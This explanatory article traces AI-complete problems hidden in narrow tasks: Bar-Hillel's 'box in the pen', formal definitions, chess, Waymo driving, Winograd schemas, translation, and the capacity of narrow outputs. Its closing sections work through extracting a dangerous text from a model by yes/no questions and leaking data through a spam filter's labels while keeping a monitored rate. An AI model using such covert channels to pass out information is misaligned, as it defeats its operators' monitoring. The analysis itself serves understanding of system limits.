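# AI-complete subproblems hidden inside apparently narrow tasks

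## What it means for a narrow task to contain an AI-complete problem

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when they think that fully solving it would require, or amount to, human-level general intelligence. They mostly apply the term to whole fields, such as understanding language or interpreting what a camera sees. But a task that looks narrow can also contain an AI-complete subproblem, which a person or program has to solve to complete the task, whether or not the task description mentions it. The standard early example comes from machine translation, where the difficulty lies in translating a single word.

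### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked what a computer would need in order to translate "The box was in the pen." The sentence comes from a short story in which a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it there.

Bar-Hillel assumed that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. If the target language has separate words for the two, the translator must choose, and a competent reader of English chooses the playpen without noticing that there was a choice. Both readings are grammatical, and a dictionary only lists the two meanings, so the choice depends on knowing that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. The reader also has to assume that circumstances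 are ordinary, since in a fairy tale the box could be in either.

Bar-Hillel argued that looking at more of the text would not necessarily let a program resolve the ambiguity. Warren Weaver had suggested this method in a 1949 memorandum that helped to start research on machine translation. He proposed taking N words on either side of the ambiguous one, with N large enough to make the meaning clear. Bar-Hillel agreed that this could make the meaning clear to an intelligent reader, for whom the author wrote the text, but a program might still fail because the surrounding words don't state how big playpens are. He also pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that chooses the meaning of *pen* only from which words appear with it will get one of them wrong.

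Bar-Hillel's colleagues always began by suggesting that the machine be given the missing knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying a translation machine with a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he thought "utterly chimerical". Even a very long list of facts would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

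He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning, but he showed only that no program could pick it from a dictionary and a grammar alone. His argument leaves open whether a machine could acquire the knowledge in some other way, and later translation systems are evidence against his view that it couldn't. His account of what the sentence demands still holds.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, anyone who promises the quality of a human translator must keep a human editor. He said that people who think otherwise commit the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed from Bull, Africa and Teichroew. A twenty-word Russian sentence might begin with tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program might cut these to about eighty (if four words still have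 three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 remain). The program has then removed almost all the possibilities, which makes the job look nearly finished, but Bar-Hillel thought that the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that a few percent would remain impossible.

### A term borrowed from complexity theory

Bar-Hillel had no name for such problems. According to the *AI-Complete* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". Erik Mueller was using the term by 1987, in a doctoral thesis on daydreaming. He considered daydreaming another AI-complete problem, meaning that anyone who could solve one of these problems could solve all the others.

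The Jargon File, a well-known dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry for *AI-complete* by 1991. The entry applies the term to "problems or subproblems" whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence, such as seeing or understanding language as well as a human. These "may appear to be modular", but as of 1991 all attempts to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* quotes the 1991 wording. A later edition of the Jargon File has the same sentence with the year changed to 2003.

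Stuart Shapiro's 1992 encyclopedia article listed natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision as AI-complete areas. His later revision, *Artificial Intelligence*, added learning and robotics, and defined an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. His argument for language is close to Bar-Hillel's. Understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. His argument for vision depends on taking "interpreting" an image "broadly enough", since "interpret images" can describe a job that needs general intelligence or one that only involves sorting bolts from nuts.

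The comparison with NP-completeness suggests something much more exact than this. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One such problem, SAT, asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Richard Karp proved this of 21 problems in 1972. A quick method for any one of them would provably give a quick method for every problem in NP, whatever researchers think of the problems.

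### Attempts at a formal definition

Several researchers have tried to give AI-completeness a similar footing. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that most humans pass and current programs fail, to keep automated visitors off websites. They conceded that nobody can prove such a test is beyond every program, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that passes. So they defined hardness by the state of the art. They define an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D is a probability distribution over S, and f is the function that gives the right answer to each instance. Some positive fraction of humans must answer correctly with probability greater than a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it always finishes within time τ and answers correctly with probability at least δ. The problem is hard if no current program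 solves it "and the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

This definition is workable, and von Ahn and colleagues applied it to reading distorted text. But it makes hardness depend on the date and on consensus, which they acknowledged, asking readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye". It also doesn't address completeness, since distorted text might be very hard to read even if a solution would not help solve any other problem.

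*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) introduces the human-assisted Turing machine, which extends the standard mathematical model of a computer by letting it consult a person. The person serves as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers one type of question in a single step. For example, a lecture at the University of Illinois Chicago explains that a machine with an oracle for SAT can tell whether a formula is unsatisfiable by asking the oracle once and reversing the answer. Yampolskiy describes a basic version of Shahaf and Amir's model, in which the human decides certain sets of yes-or-no questions in constant time, and refinements that account for the time the human takes, the probability of a correct answer, or a reward, since people do better when paid. An algorithm's complexity is then a pair, the human's share of the work and the machine's.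 According to a University of Illinois account of his project, Amir was motivated by the way researchers had been splitting hard AI problems into elements and solving each in isolation, and so missing the core computational issue.

Counting the human's share of the work separately is also useful in practice. Yampolskiy mentions Cyphermint, a check-cashing system in which human workers compared a snapshot of the customer with the picture taken at enrolment. To the customer, the system looked like a machine doing a bounded job, but a person out of sight did the open-ended part. Descriptions of a system can easily leave out such human work. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later proposed a Human Oracle Model for measuring it.

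Yampolskiy stayed closest to the original theory. His human oracle takes a string of text and returns a string. In one version, HumanBest, it can compute whatever the union of all human minds can compute; in another, HumanAverage, it returns the average decision of all those minds. An AI problem is any problem that the oracle can solve. The definitions follow:

- A problem C is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.
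- A problem H is AI-hard if there is an AI-complete problem that a machine could solve in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for H.
- A problem X is AI-easy if a machine could solve X in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must answer a judge's questions as a human would. He argued that any AI problem can be posed in this test, with its input as the question and its solution as the expected answer. He then reduced the Turing test to question answering, and reduced question answering to understanding speech by running the written question through text-to-speech software.

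These definitions follow the form of complexity theory but lack its rigor, because nobody has specified what the human oracle computes as exactly as mathematicians can define SAT. The definitions don't settle which people belong to the oracle or how long they may think, and HumanBest and HumanAverage need not solve the same problems. Yampolskiy had to limit the computer help that the humans receive to converting data into a form they can perceive, because otherwise the oracle would also have the powers of a computer. Often there is also no agreed right answer. Shapiro observed that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and so there can be none for programs.

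Polynomial time also fits AI problems badly. It describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, and von Ahn and colleagues noted that AI problems, as they defined them, do not involve such growth. People can read only so much in a lifetime, so a realistic human oracle can answer only finitely many questions, and in complexity theory every finite problem is trivial because a large enough table of answers solves it. The Turing-test proof is nearly circular because the judge may ask anything, which allows any question to be part of the test.

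In *AI-completeness* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, considered the notion worthwhile, although nobody had proved any problem AI-complete. Yampolskiy's later proofs are only as sound as the oracle he assumes. According to the Alignment Forum entry, people ordinarily use the term to describe a problem's difficulty qualitatively.

### Three claims under one name

People who call a task AI-complete may mean that it needs broad knowledge, that it needs open-ended reasoning, or that solving it would yield a usable general intelligence, and one of these can be true without the others.

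Bar-Hillel's playpen is mainly about knowledge. His eight chairs are about reasoning, since no stock of facts, however large, contains every inference that someone might need. McCarthy's own candidate for an AI-complete problem shows reasoning with hardly any knowledge at all. It was the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, and finding examples wherever the sentence says that something exists. A machine that could do this would solve any problem that someone had managed to state in first-order logic, but the facts would have to come from whoever wrote the statement. (McCarthy pointed out that no algorithm decides validity in general, so the candidate may not qualify.)

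The claim about general intelligence is the most ambitious of the three, and the mathematician Timothy Chow (2007) gave a careful version of it in *AI-completeness*. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence, even if the first solver can do nothing else. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete, because our methods for solving it give no clue to producing original mathematics. Chow conjectured that the same is true of chess, go and every other two-player strategy game that humans can follow, even though, with suitable limits on size, chess and go seem to belong to a higher complexity class than theorem-proving. If he is right, a problem's computational difficulty is a poor guide to whether it is AI-complete.

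The knowledge and reasoning that a task requires matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a machine with it. If a program that sorts patients by urgency misjudges an unusual case, the harm is the same whether or not the methods used to build it could also produce a program that writes novels.

### Bounded tasks, open-ended tasks and hidden generality

A task is bounded if someone can specify its possible inputs, correct outputs and relevant facts in advance. A bounded task can still be very large. Chess has far more positions than anyone could list, but a few pages of rules determine them all. In an open-ended task, facts or considerations that nobody listed in advance can change the right answer. Translating *pen* is open-ended, even though the output is a single word.

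A task has hidden generality when it requires broad knowledge, open-ended reasoning, modelling of people or long planning that its description does not show. For example, translating a sentence can require knowledge about toy boxes, which the instruction "translate this sentence" does not mention. Hidden generality enters tasks in five main ways.

The most obvious way for a narrow task to contain an AI-complete problem is to accept open inputs. If users of a translator can submit any sentence, they can submit one about boxes and playpens, and the translator's builder has in effect committed to handling it. Restricting what users can submit prevents this, but the task may still contain an AI-complete problem for other reasons.

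The specification of a task, the written statement of what counts as doing it correctly, can leave requirements unstated. Yampolskiy's example is a student assignment, "Write a program to play Tic-Tac-Toe." The assignment omits the requirement that the program reply in less than a minute. Students infer this from common sense, as they would many other conditions the teacher never thought of. Writing a satisfactory program is less bounded than the game itself, because the right result depends on what the teacher would find acceptable.

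In some tasks, most of the difficulty is working out what other people think or want. Amir's project listed interpreting the intentions of laws and law-makers among the things that humans find easy and AI researchers find hard. A negotiator has to estimate what the other side will accept, and a tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. No reference work contains either answer, and the other person may be hiding it.

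When a method works nearly all the time, its rare errors can be hard to catch. Bar-Hillel discussed special glossaries that give a Russian word the one English meaning it almost always has in chemistry papers. He did not doubt that they were effective, and he worried about them for that reason. When the word occasionally means something else, the translated sentence makes sense but is wrong, and the human editor has no basis for correcting it. Recognising an exceptional case can take much wider knowledge than handling the usual ones.

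The remaining route is a long horizon, where many dependent steps or a long time separate an action from the result used to judge it. Chow remarked in a follow-up message that the time frame of a task seems very important, noting that great novels and first-rate mathematics take years. Each step in such work may be small enough to describe and check, but whether it was a good step depends on what comes after it. For example, a tutor's explanation that seems clear in October can turn out to have been the wrong one when the pupil sits the exam in June.

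## What happened to tasks once called AI-complete

Anyone who calls a task AI-complete is predicting that no narrow system will ever do all of it. People made this prediction, with or without the term, about chess, driving, pronoun puzzles and translation, and machines now do enough of each to test it. A narrow method was enough for chess. Systems built only for driving handle the common cases but not all the others. Pronoun puzzles and translation are increasingly done by language models, which learn from text of every kind and can do many other tasks, and this outcome is the hardest to interpret.

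### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there might one day be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs. He suggested that one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to discuss poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue played chess by search. A program of this kind generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on for several moves ahead. A formula scores each final position on things like the pieces left and the safety of the kings. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions that can follow if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, since the opponent will choose what is worst for the program. It plays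 the move with the best resulting score. Faster hardware lets it look further ahead, and the procedure requires no knowledge of anything except chess.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Deep Blue had lost its first match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved, because the program could beat almost anyone. It could only generate "a next move of extraordinary quality" and could not answer questions about what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

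Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and steering play there, which Deep Blue could not do. But in 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch, still without this ability. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable outside chess, which may well be true but is no longer a claim about what chess requires.

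Hofstadter mistakenly inferred what chess requires from how people play it. People play chess with the same minds they use for everything else, so it was natural to think that playing very well would take such a mind. He later complained, in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*, that nobody had learned from Deep Blue's success how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who studies thinking, but anyone who only wanted a program that wins already had one. Explaining the game to a pupil remained unsolved, but that is a different and much more open-ended task.

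### Driving

Elon Musk made a similar inference about cars. At a 2022 TED event, he said that to do full self-driving properly "you have to solve real-world AI", because road networks are designed for human eyes and brains (CleanTechnica, *Elon Musk’s TED Talk*, 2022). He did not say how close "real-world AI" is to human-level general intelligence. Marcus's *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* attributed the difficulty to edge cases, unusual situations that confuse machine learning systems and become more numerous as a domain gets more complicated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed that driving requires general intelligence, writing that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, but a self-driving car does not need that level of intelligence.

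Companies made the problem easier by taking on only part of it. Each driverless system has an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions it is approved for, which might be certain districts of a city, in certain weather, below a certain speed. The standard scale of driving automation depends on this idea. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions, while a Level 5 vehicle would do so under all conditions. Level 5 vehicles do not exist. If the prediction was about driving anywhere a person can, no company has yet refuted it.

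Within their domains, though, Level 4 cars drive a great deal. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. The domain also keeps growing. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

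The safety record is good. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is roughly three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the human benchmark. This is the company's own analysis, but the insurance institute also found a large advantage. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag puts the distance there at only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the study's average rate, so the Austin figure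 means very little.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had trouble. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The ban will stay until the company shows that it has corrected the problems, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

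None of these November incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not show up in a comparison of crash rates. But they do show the limits of describing the driving task by its operational design domain. The domain can include or exclude freeways, but it can't list every arrangement of cones, signs and parked police cars that temporarily changes the rules of a road. A driver has to work out what the road crew or the officers want. That looks like the kind of open-ended demand Marcus had in mind, and the failure of the corrections made after May suggests that it is hard to remove. Still, better detection of construction zones might be enough, without general intelligence.

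People also help the cars from a distance. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company told Senator Ed Markey that these agents give advice and do not steer. The one exception, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), is that some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, which the company says has happened only in training. Markey's office, which questioned seven companies, says remote operators give approvals or clarifications when a car meets a difficult or confusing situation.

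With one agent for every 43 vehicles, people cannot be doing much of the driving. But the ratio doesn't show how often cars request help, or how many trips would fail if nobody responded. The agents do what can be called residual human work, the open-ended part of a task that a person does unnoticed and that makes the automated part look bounded. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the result is "highly automated" but not autonomous. If the job is to carry passengers around parts of a city more safely than human drivers do, a system built only for driving does it with some human help. What remains is the unusual situations, and the cars have to handle at least some of them safely before a remote agent can respond.

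### Pronoun puzzles

Researchers who wanted to measure understanding directly looked for a small task that nobody could do without common sense. The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought he had found one in pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. His model was an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Since only one word changes, a reader seems to need some knowledge of why councils refuse permits. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Levesque proposed the test in 2010 and 2011 and published an expanded version with Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Another of his examples, about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase, needs much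 the same knowledge as Bar-Hillel's box and pen.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and asks which of two things the pronoun refers to. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearer noun, is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. The test's designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by noting which words often appear together. For example, "racecar" and "fast" tend to occur in the same texts, so they ruled out a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going "so fast".

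In 2016, six systems tried 60 related pronoun problems at the only public competition, and the best scored 58%. On the standard set of 273 sentences, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people. Both used language models trained to predict words in large collections of text, which researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) on puzzles of the same type.

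Some of the test sentences were easier than intended. Kocijan and colleagues review work by Trichelair and colleagues, who found that simple word patterns could solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can choose the roof from word patterns alone, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees.

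These 37 sentences can't account for the whole result. A program that solved all of them and guessed the rest would score about 57%, whereas a system that scored 90.1% must have solved at least 209 of the other 236, or 89%. But subtler problems may have affected those too. Elazar and colleagues blamed lax scoring, cues that remained in the sentences after attempts to remove them, and knowledge and reasoning that the models could pick up from their huge training texts. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

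Whether a model cheats on a pronoun-resolution test by absorbing the answers from its training text depends on what the test is for. A program that resolves pronouns inside a translator may take its knowledge from anywhere. But as a measure of common sense, the test was supposed to show that a program could reason out the answer, and an absorbed answer doesn't show that.

Hofstadter, who had expected too much of chess programs in 1979, warned Davis in February 2011 that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Two months later, Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan later built a system that scored 72.5% on the challenge when he was a graduate student.

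Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the people who had proposed the test, concluded that solving it is no substitute for common-sense reasoning. They noted that models that choose the right answer often can't identify the right explanation for it. Their evidence that common sense remained unsolved dates from 2022, and language models have improved greatly since. But their point about the test doesn't depend on the date, because a few hundred published puzzle sentences cover only a small part of what common sense is good for.

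### Translation

A good translation is useful however a system produces it. Bar-Hillel had predicted that machines would never match human translators without a human editor. The first systems to cast doubt on his prediction learned from examples. Statistical systems used large collections of texts and their translations to estimate which phrases correspond and which sequences of words are likely in the target language. Neural systems later replaced these separate estimates with a single network trained on sentences paired with their translations.

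A neural network trained only to translate can still pick up some knowledge of the world, because the texts it learns from describe the world. If the training sentences contain enough boxes, toys and children's pens, the network may choose the right word for "pen" even though nobody gave it a list of facts about playpens. Developers got round Bar-Hillel's objection that nobody could write the encyclopedia a translator needs, at least for common knowledge that texts reflect.

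Some researchers thought a narrow method was enough to translate certain kinds of writing. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people judge translations, cites an earlier paper on the subject. According to that paper's title, a deep learning system had reached quality "comparable to human professionals" on news. If that is right, a narrow method is enough for news, which is mostly conventional prose about events that other texts also describe, but it may not be enough for every text a customer submits.

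Large language models then entered the field. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists the organisers' reports. The 2023 report's title says the language models are "not quite there yet". The 2024 title says that their era has arrived but that machine translation "is not solved yet", and the 2025 title calls for an end to "evaluating on easy test sets". Titles are weak evidence, but the last one suggests that systems had become so good that ordinary test material no longer revealed their faults.

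Measuring what machine translation still gets wrong has become a problem in itself. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their ranking, which was based on automatic scoring, might favour systems that use re-ranking. These systems produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. If a similar program then grades the result, the system has in effect chosen its translations to suit the test. Kocmi and colleagues said that the official ranking would rest on human evaluation, which is more reliable.

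Human judges have weaknesses too. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) had crowd workers judge German–English translations from the 2022 comparison. Like earlier research, the study found that these workers tend to mark down human translations that depart from a reference translation and to favour literal machine output. WMT now uses professional translators who can read the source text.

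This bias matters most for literature. A literary translator often departs from the literal wording on purpose, to keep a joke, a rhythm or a character's way of speaking, and judges who reward literalness will penalise those choices. They could rate a machine level with a professional because they can't see what the professional added. Judges who see only isolated passages also can't notice damage that spans a long text. For example, how a translator renders a nickname in the first chapter may determine whether a pun works in the twentieth. Automatic scores and crowd ratings of this kind therefore can't establish that machines translate novels as well as people do, even where they show machines ahead. A remainder is most likely in literary and long-document translation, where these methods are least able to measure it.

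### When a general system does the task

Even if a language model translates as well as a professional, its success doesn't settle whether the task needed broad abilities. One reader might say that Bar-Hillel was right about the task, since machines reached that level only after acquiring something like his universal encyclopedia. Another might say that translation never needed human-level intelligence, since the model doesn't have it.

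A general model's success at a task once called AI-complete doesn't show that the task requires general intelligence, because a system may have abilities it doesn't need for the job. Kasparov had general intelligence and played superb chess, but programs without it later played even better. Developers also have commercial reasons to use a general model. Once a company has one, applying it to translation may cost less than building a separate translator, so the choice of system is weak evidence of what the task requires.

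A language model's success at translation cannot show that broad abilities are unnecessary for the task, because the model has those abilities to a large degree. Showing that would take a system that translated equally well without them. If the model falls short of human-level general intelligence, its success would count against the strict claim that translation requires that level, but translation may still require wide knowledge and some open-ended reasoning.

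Comparisons with narrower systems are more informative. Researchers could train one system only on translations and another on text of every kind, put similar effort into both, and see where the first falls behind. If it failed mainly on sentences that depend on unstated facts about the world, that would be evidence that translation needs something the broader training supplied. Such failures only make it more plausible that a task is AI-complete, and a single narrow system that does the whole task would refute the label. Chess programs lost to the best human players for decades before one beat the world champion in 1997, so their earlier defeats were not proof that chess needs general intelligence.

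## Narrow inputs and narrow outputs

Developers can narrow a system by restricting its inputs or its outputs. A chess program accepts only chess positions, and a spam filter can only mark an email as spam or let it through. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce, so even a system that only answers yes or no may have a difficult task.

Suppose a company asks a program whether a contract permits a sale, and the program can answer only yes or no. One clause may grant permission, while another defines "sale" and a schedule at the back makes an exception. A later letter between the parties may have changed all of them. If the contract allows a sale only with the landlord's consent, and forbids the landlord to refuse unreasonably, the program has to judge whether a refusal was reasonable. That can depend on what the buyer plans to do with the building and how courts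 have treated similar refusals, neither of which is in the contract. To be reliably right, a lawyer who answers only yes or no must do the same thinking as one who writes a ten-page opinion. The one-word answer is also harder to check, because a client who reads the opinion might notice that the lawyer missed the letter.

### The encoding test

Yampolskiy suggested that a task might be AI-complete if any question from a Turing test can be written as an instance of the task, and any solution to that instance counts as an answer to the question.

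The contract question meets both conditions, although its output is a single word. Two parties could agree that a sale may go ahead only if a certain bridge is safe, or only if a certain joke is funny. They could make the sale depend on any yes-or-no question that one person can ask another, and the right answer about the sale would then be the right answer to that question. For a question whose answer is a word or a sentence, several contracts could recover the answer one character at a time. Five yes-or-no questions can identify one of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), since 2⁵ = 32.

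A developer who promises to handle any contract has promised to handle contracts like these, even though nobody drafts them. A clause about reasonable refusals is nearly as open-ended. Yampolskiy's list of likely AI-complete problems includes two others with tiny outputs: judging a Turing test, where the output is "human" or "machine", and choosing the sense of an ambiguous word, such as Bar-Hillel's *pen*.

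In Yampolskiy's view, chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can hold only limited information. That limit can be calculated from the number of legal positions, which the computer scientist John Tromp estimated in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (2025). He sampled two million positions at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ that contains every legal one, and checked which could arise in a real game. A little over 5% could, which gives the total in his title.

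Choosing one of N possible positions conveys log₂ N bits of information. Chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and log₂(4.8 × 10⁴⁴) ≈ 148.4, so 149 binary digits are enough to give each position its own number. A character from a 27-symbol alphabet takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and 148.4 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 31.2, so one chess position can encode any 31-character message. The question "Does this contract permit the sale" has 34 characters and is too long to encode this way, as is the contract itself.

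A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty or hold a black or white stone. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) calculated the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ according to the ChessProgramming.org entry *John Tromp*. One position can therefore encode about 566 bits, or 119 characters of text written with 26 letters and a space. As a rough check, three points have 27 possible arrangements, enough for one character, so 361 points would hold 120 characters if every arrangement were legal. Many Turing test questions are short enough to fit. A board of roughly 300 by 300 points could hold 30,000 characters, about the length of a 5,000-word contract.

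An open input makes a task open-ended only if the correct output depends on the input's meaning, and therefore on facts about whatever the input describes. A program that counts words accepts any contract, but its correct output never depends on what the contract means. Similarly, a large enough Go board has the capacity to hold a question about a lease, spelled out in stones, but the rules of Go determine the best move whatever the stones spell, and that move doesn't answer the question. Go on such a board is therefore not a candidate for AI-completeness, despite the capacity of its input.

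A cleverer encoding might arrange the stones so that the winning move depends on the answer to the question. Mathematicians can do this for certain logical puzzles on enlarged boards. But to do it for the lease, whoever arranged the stones would first have to work out which facts about the landlord matter and how they bear on the refusal, so the open-ended part of the job would be finished before the Go program ran.

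### One system of each kind

Inputs and outputs can be narrow or wide independently of each other, so there are four combinations.

| | Narrow output | Wide output |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow input | Deep Blue: takes a chess position, returns a legal move | AlphaFold 2: takes a protein's sequence, returns its three-dimensional structure |
| Open input | Gmail's spam filter: takes any email, returns "spam" or "not spam" | ChatGPT: takes any request, returns text on any subject |

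Deep Blue is the clearest example of a system with narrow inputs and narrow outputs. Its input could only be a chess position, and its output was a move, usually chosen from a few dozen legal ones.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids and related sequences from databases. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 300 can carry 300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,297 bits, more than twice as much as a Go position. The input is still narrow, because the letters always stand for a molecule whose shape is determined by chemistry, even if they happen to spell a sentence. The output is harder to classify. It is wide in amount, since it gives positions for thousands of atoms, and people can use a structure in ways the program doesn't control, but it always describes a molecule. AlphaFold 3 accepts a wider range of inputs and can also handle nucleic acids and small molecules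 in combination with proteins, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

A spam filter must handle anything that anyone can write in an email. Most spam is easy to recognise, but whether an invoice is fraudulent can depend on whether the recipient ordered anything, which the message may not reveal. Yampolskiy listed spam prevention among systems that use people to solve problems thought to be AI-complete, because it becomes easy when people vote on the messages they receive. Gmail users do some of this work when they click "Report spam".

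ChatGPT belongs in the remaining cell because neither its requests nor its replies have a fixed subject. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how language processing used to need separate models for translation, question answering and summaries, whereas a single language model now does all of these and writes code.

If a company allowed ChatGPT to reply only "spam" or "not spam", it would narrow the system's outputs but not its inputs. The system could do much less, but it would still have to understand an emailed invoice to judge whether it was spam.

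### What a narrow output limits

A narrow output usefully limits what a system can do. A spam filter can lose an important message, but it can't write a fraudulent one or send anybody money. A narrow output also limits the information each answer can carry to log₂ k bits for k possible answers, which is one bit for yes or no.

The limit weakens quickly as answers accumulate, because n yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million, and 33 about 8.6 billion, enough to single out any person alive. Suppose a model contains a dangerous set of instructions 2,000 characters long and will answer any question with yes or no. At five questions per character, a user could extract the whole text with 10,000 questions, as long as the answers were consistent. A script asking one question per second would finish in under three hours.

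A spam filter doesn't allow this, because its users can't choose the question. But someone who had tampered with a filter could still make it pass on information through its pattern of labels. A filter that labels a million messages a day could send out up to a million bits, or about 210,000 characters. If its operators expect it to mark 1% of messages as spam and would notice any other rate, each label can carry only about 0.08 bits on average:

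−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08

The daily maximum then falls to about 17,000 characters. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves room for several pages of text.

The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure its consequences, which depend on how the answer is used. "Yes, the contract permits the sale" carries at most one bit whether the building is worth £100,000 or £100 million. Suppose a program checks 10,000 contracts for a firm and gets 1% of them wrong. If a lawyer reviews every answer and catches 90% of the 100 mistakes, 10 remain. If other software acts on the answers automatically, all 100 take effect, even though the program's output is just as narrow. The lawyer may also review less carefully over time, because the program is right 99 times out of 100.

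### Nielsen's objection

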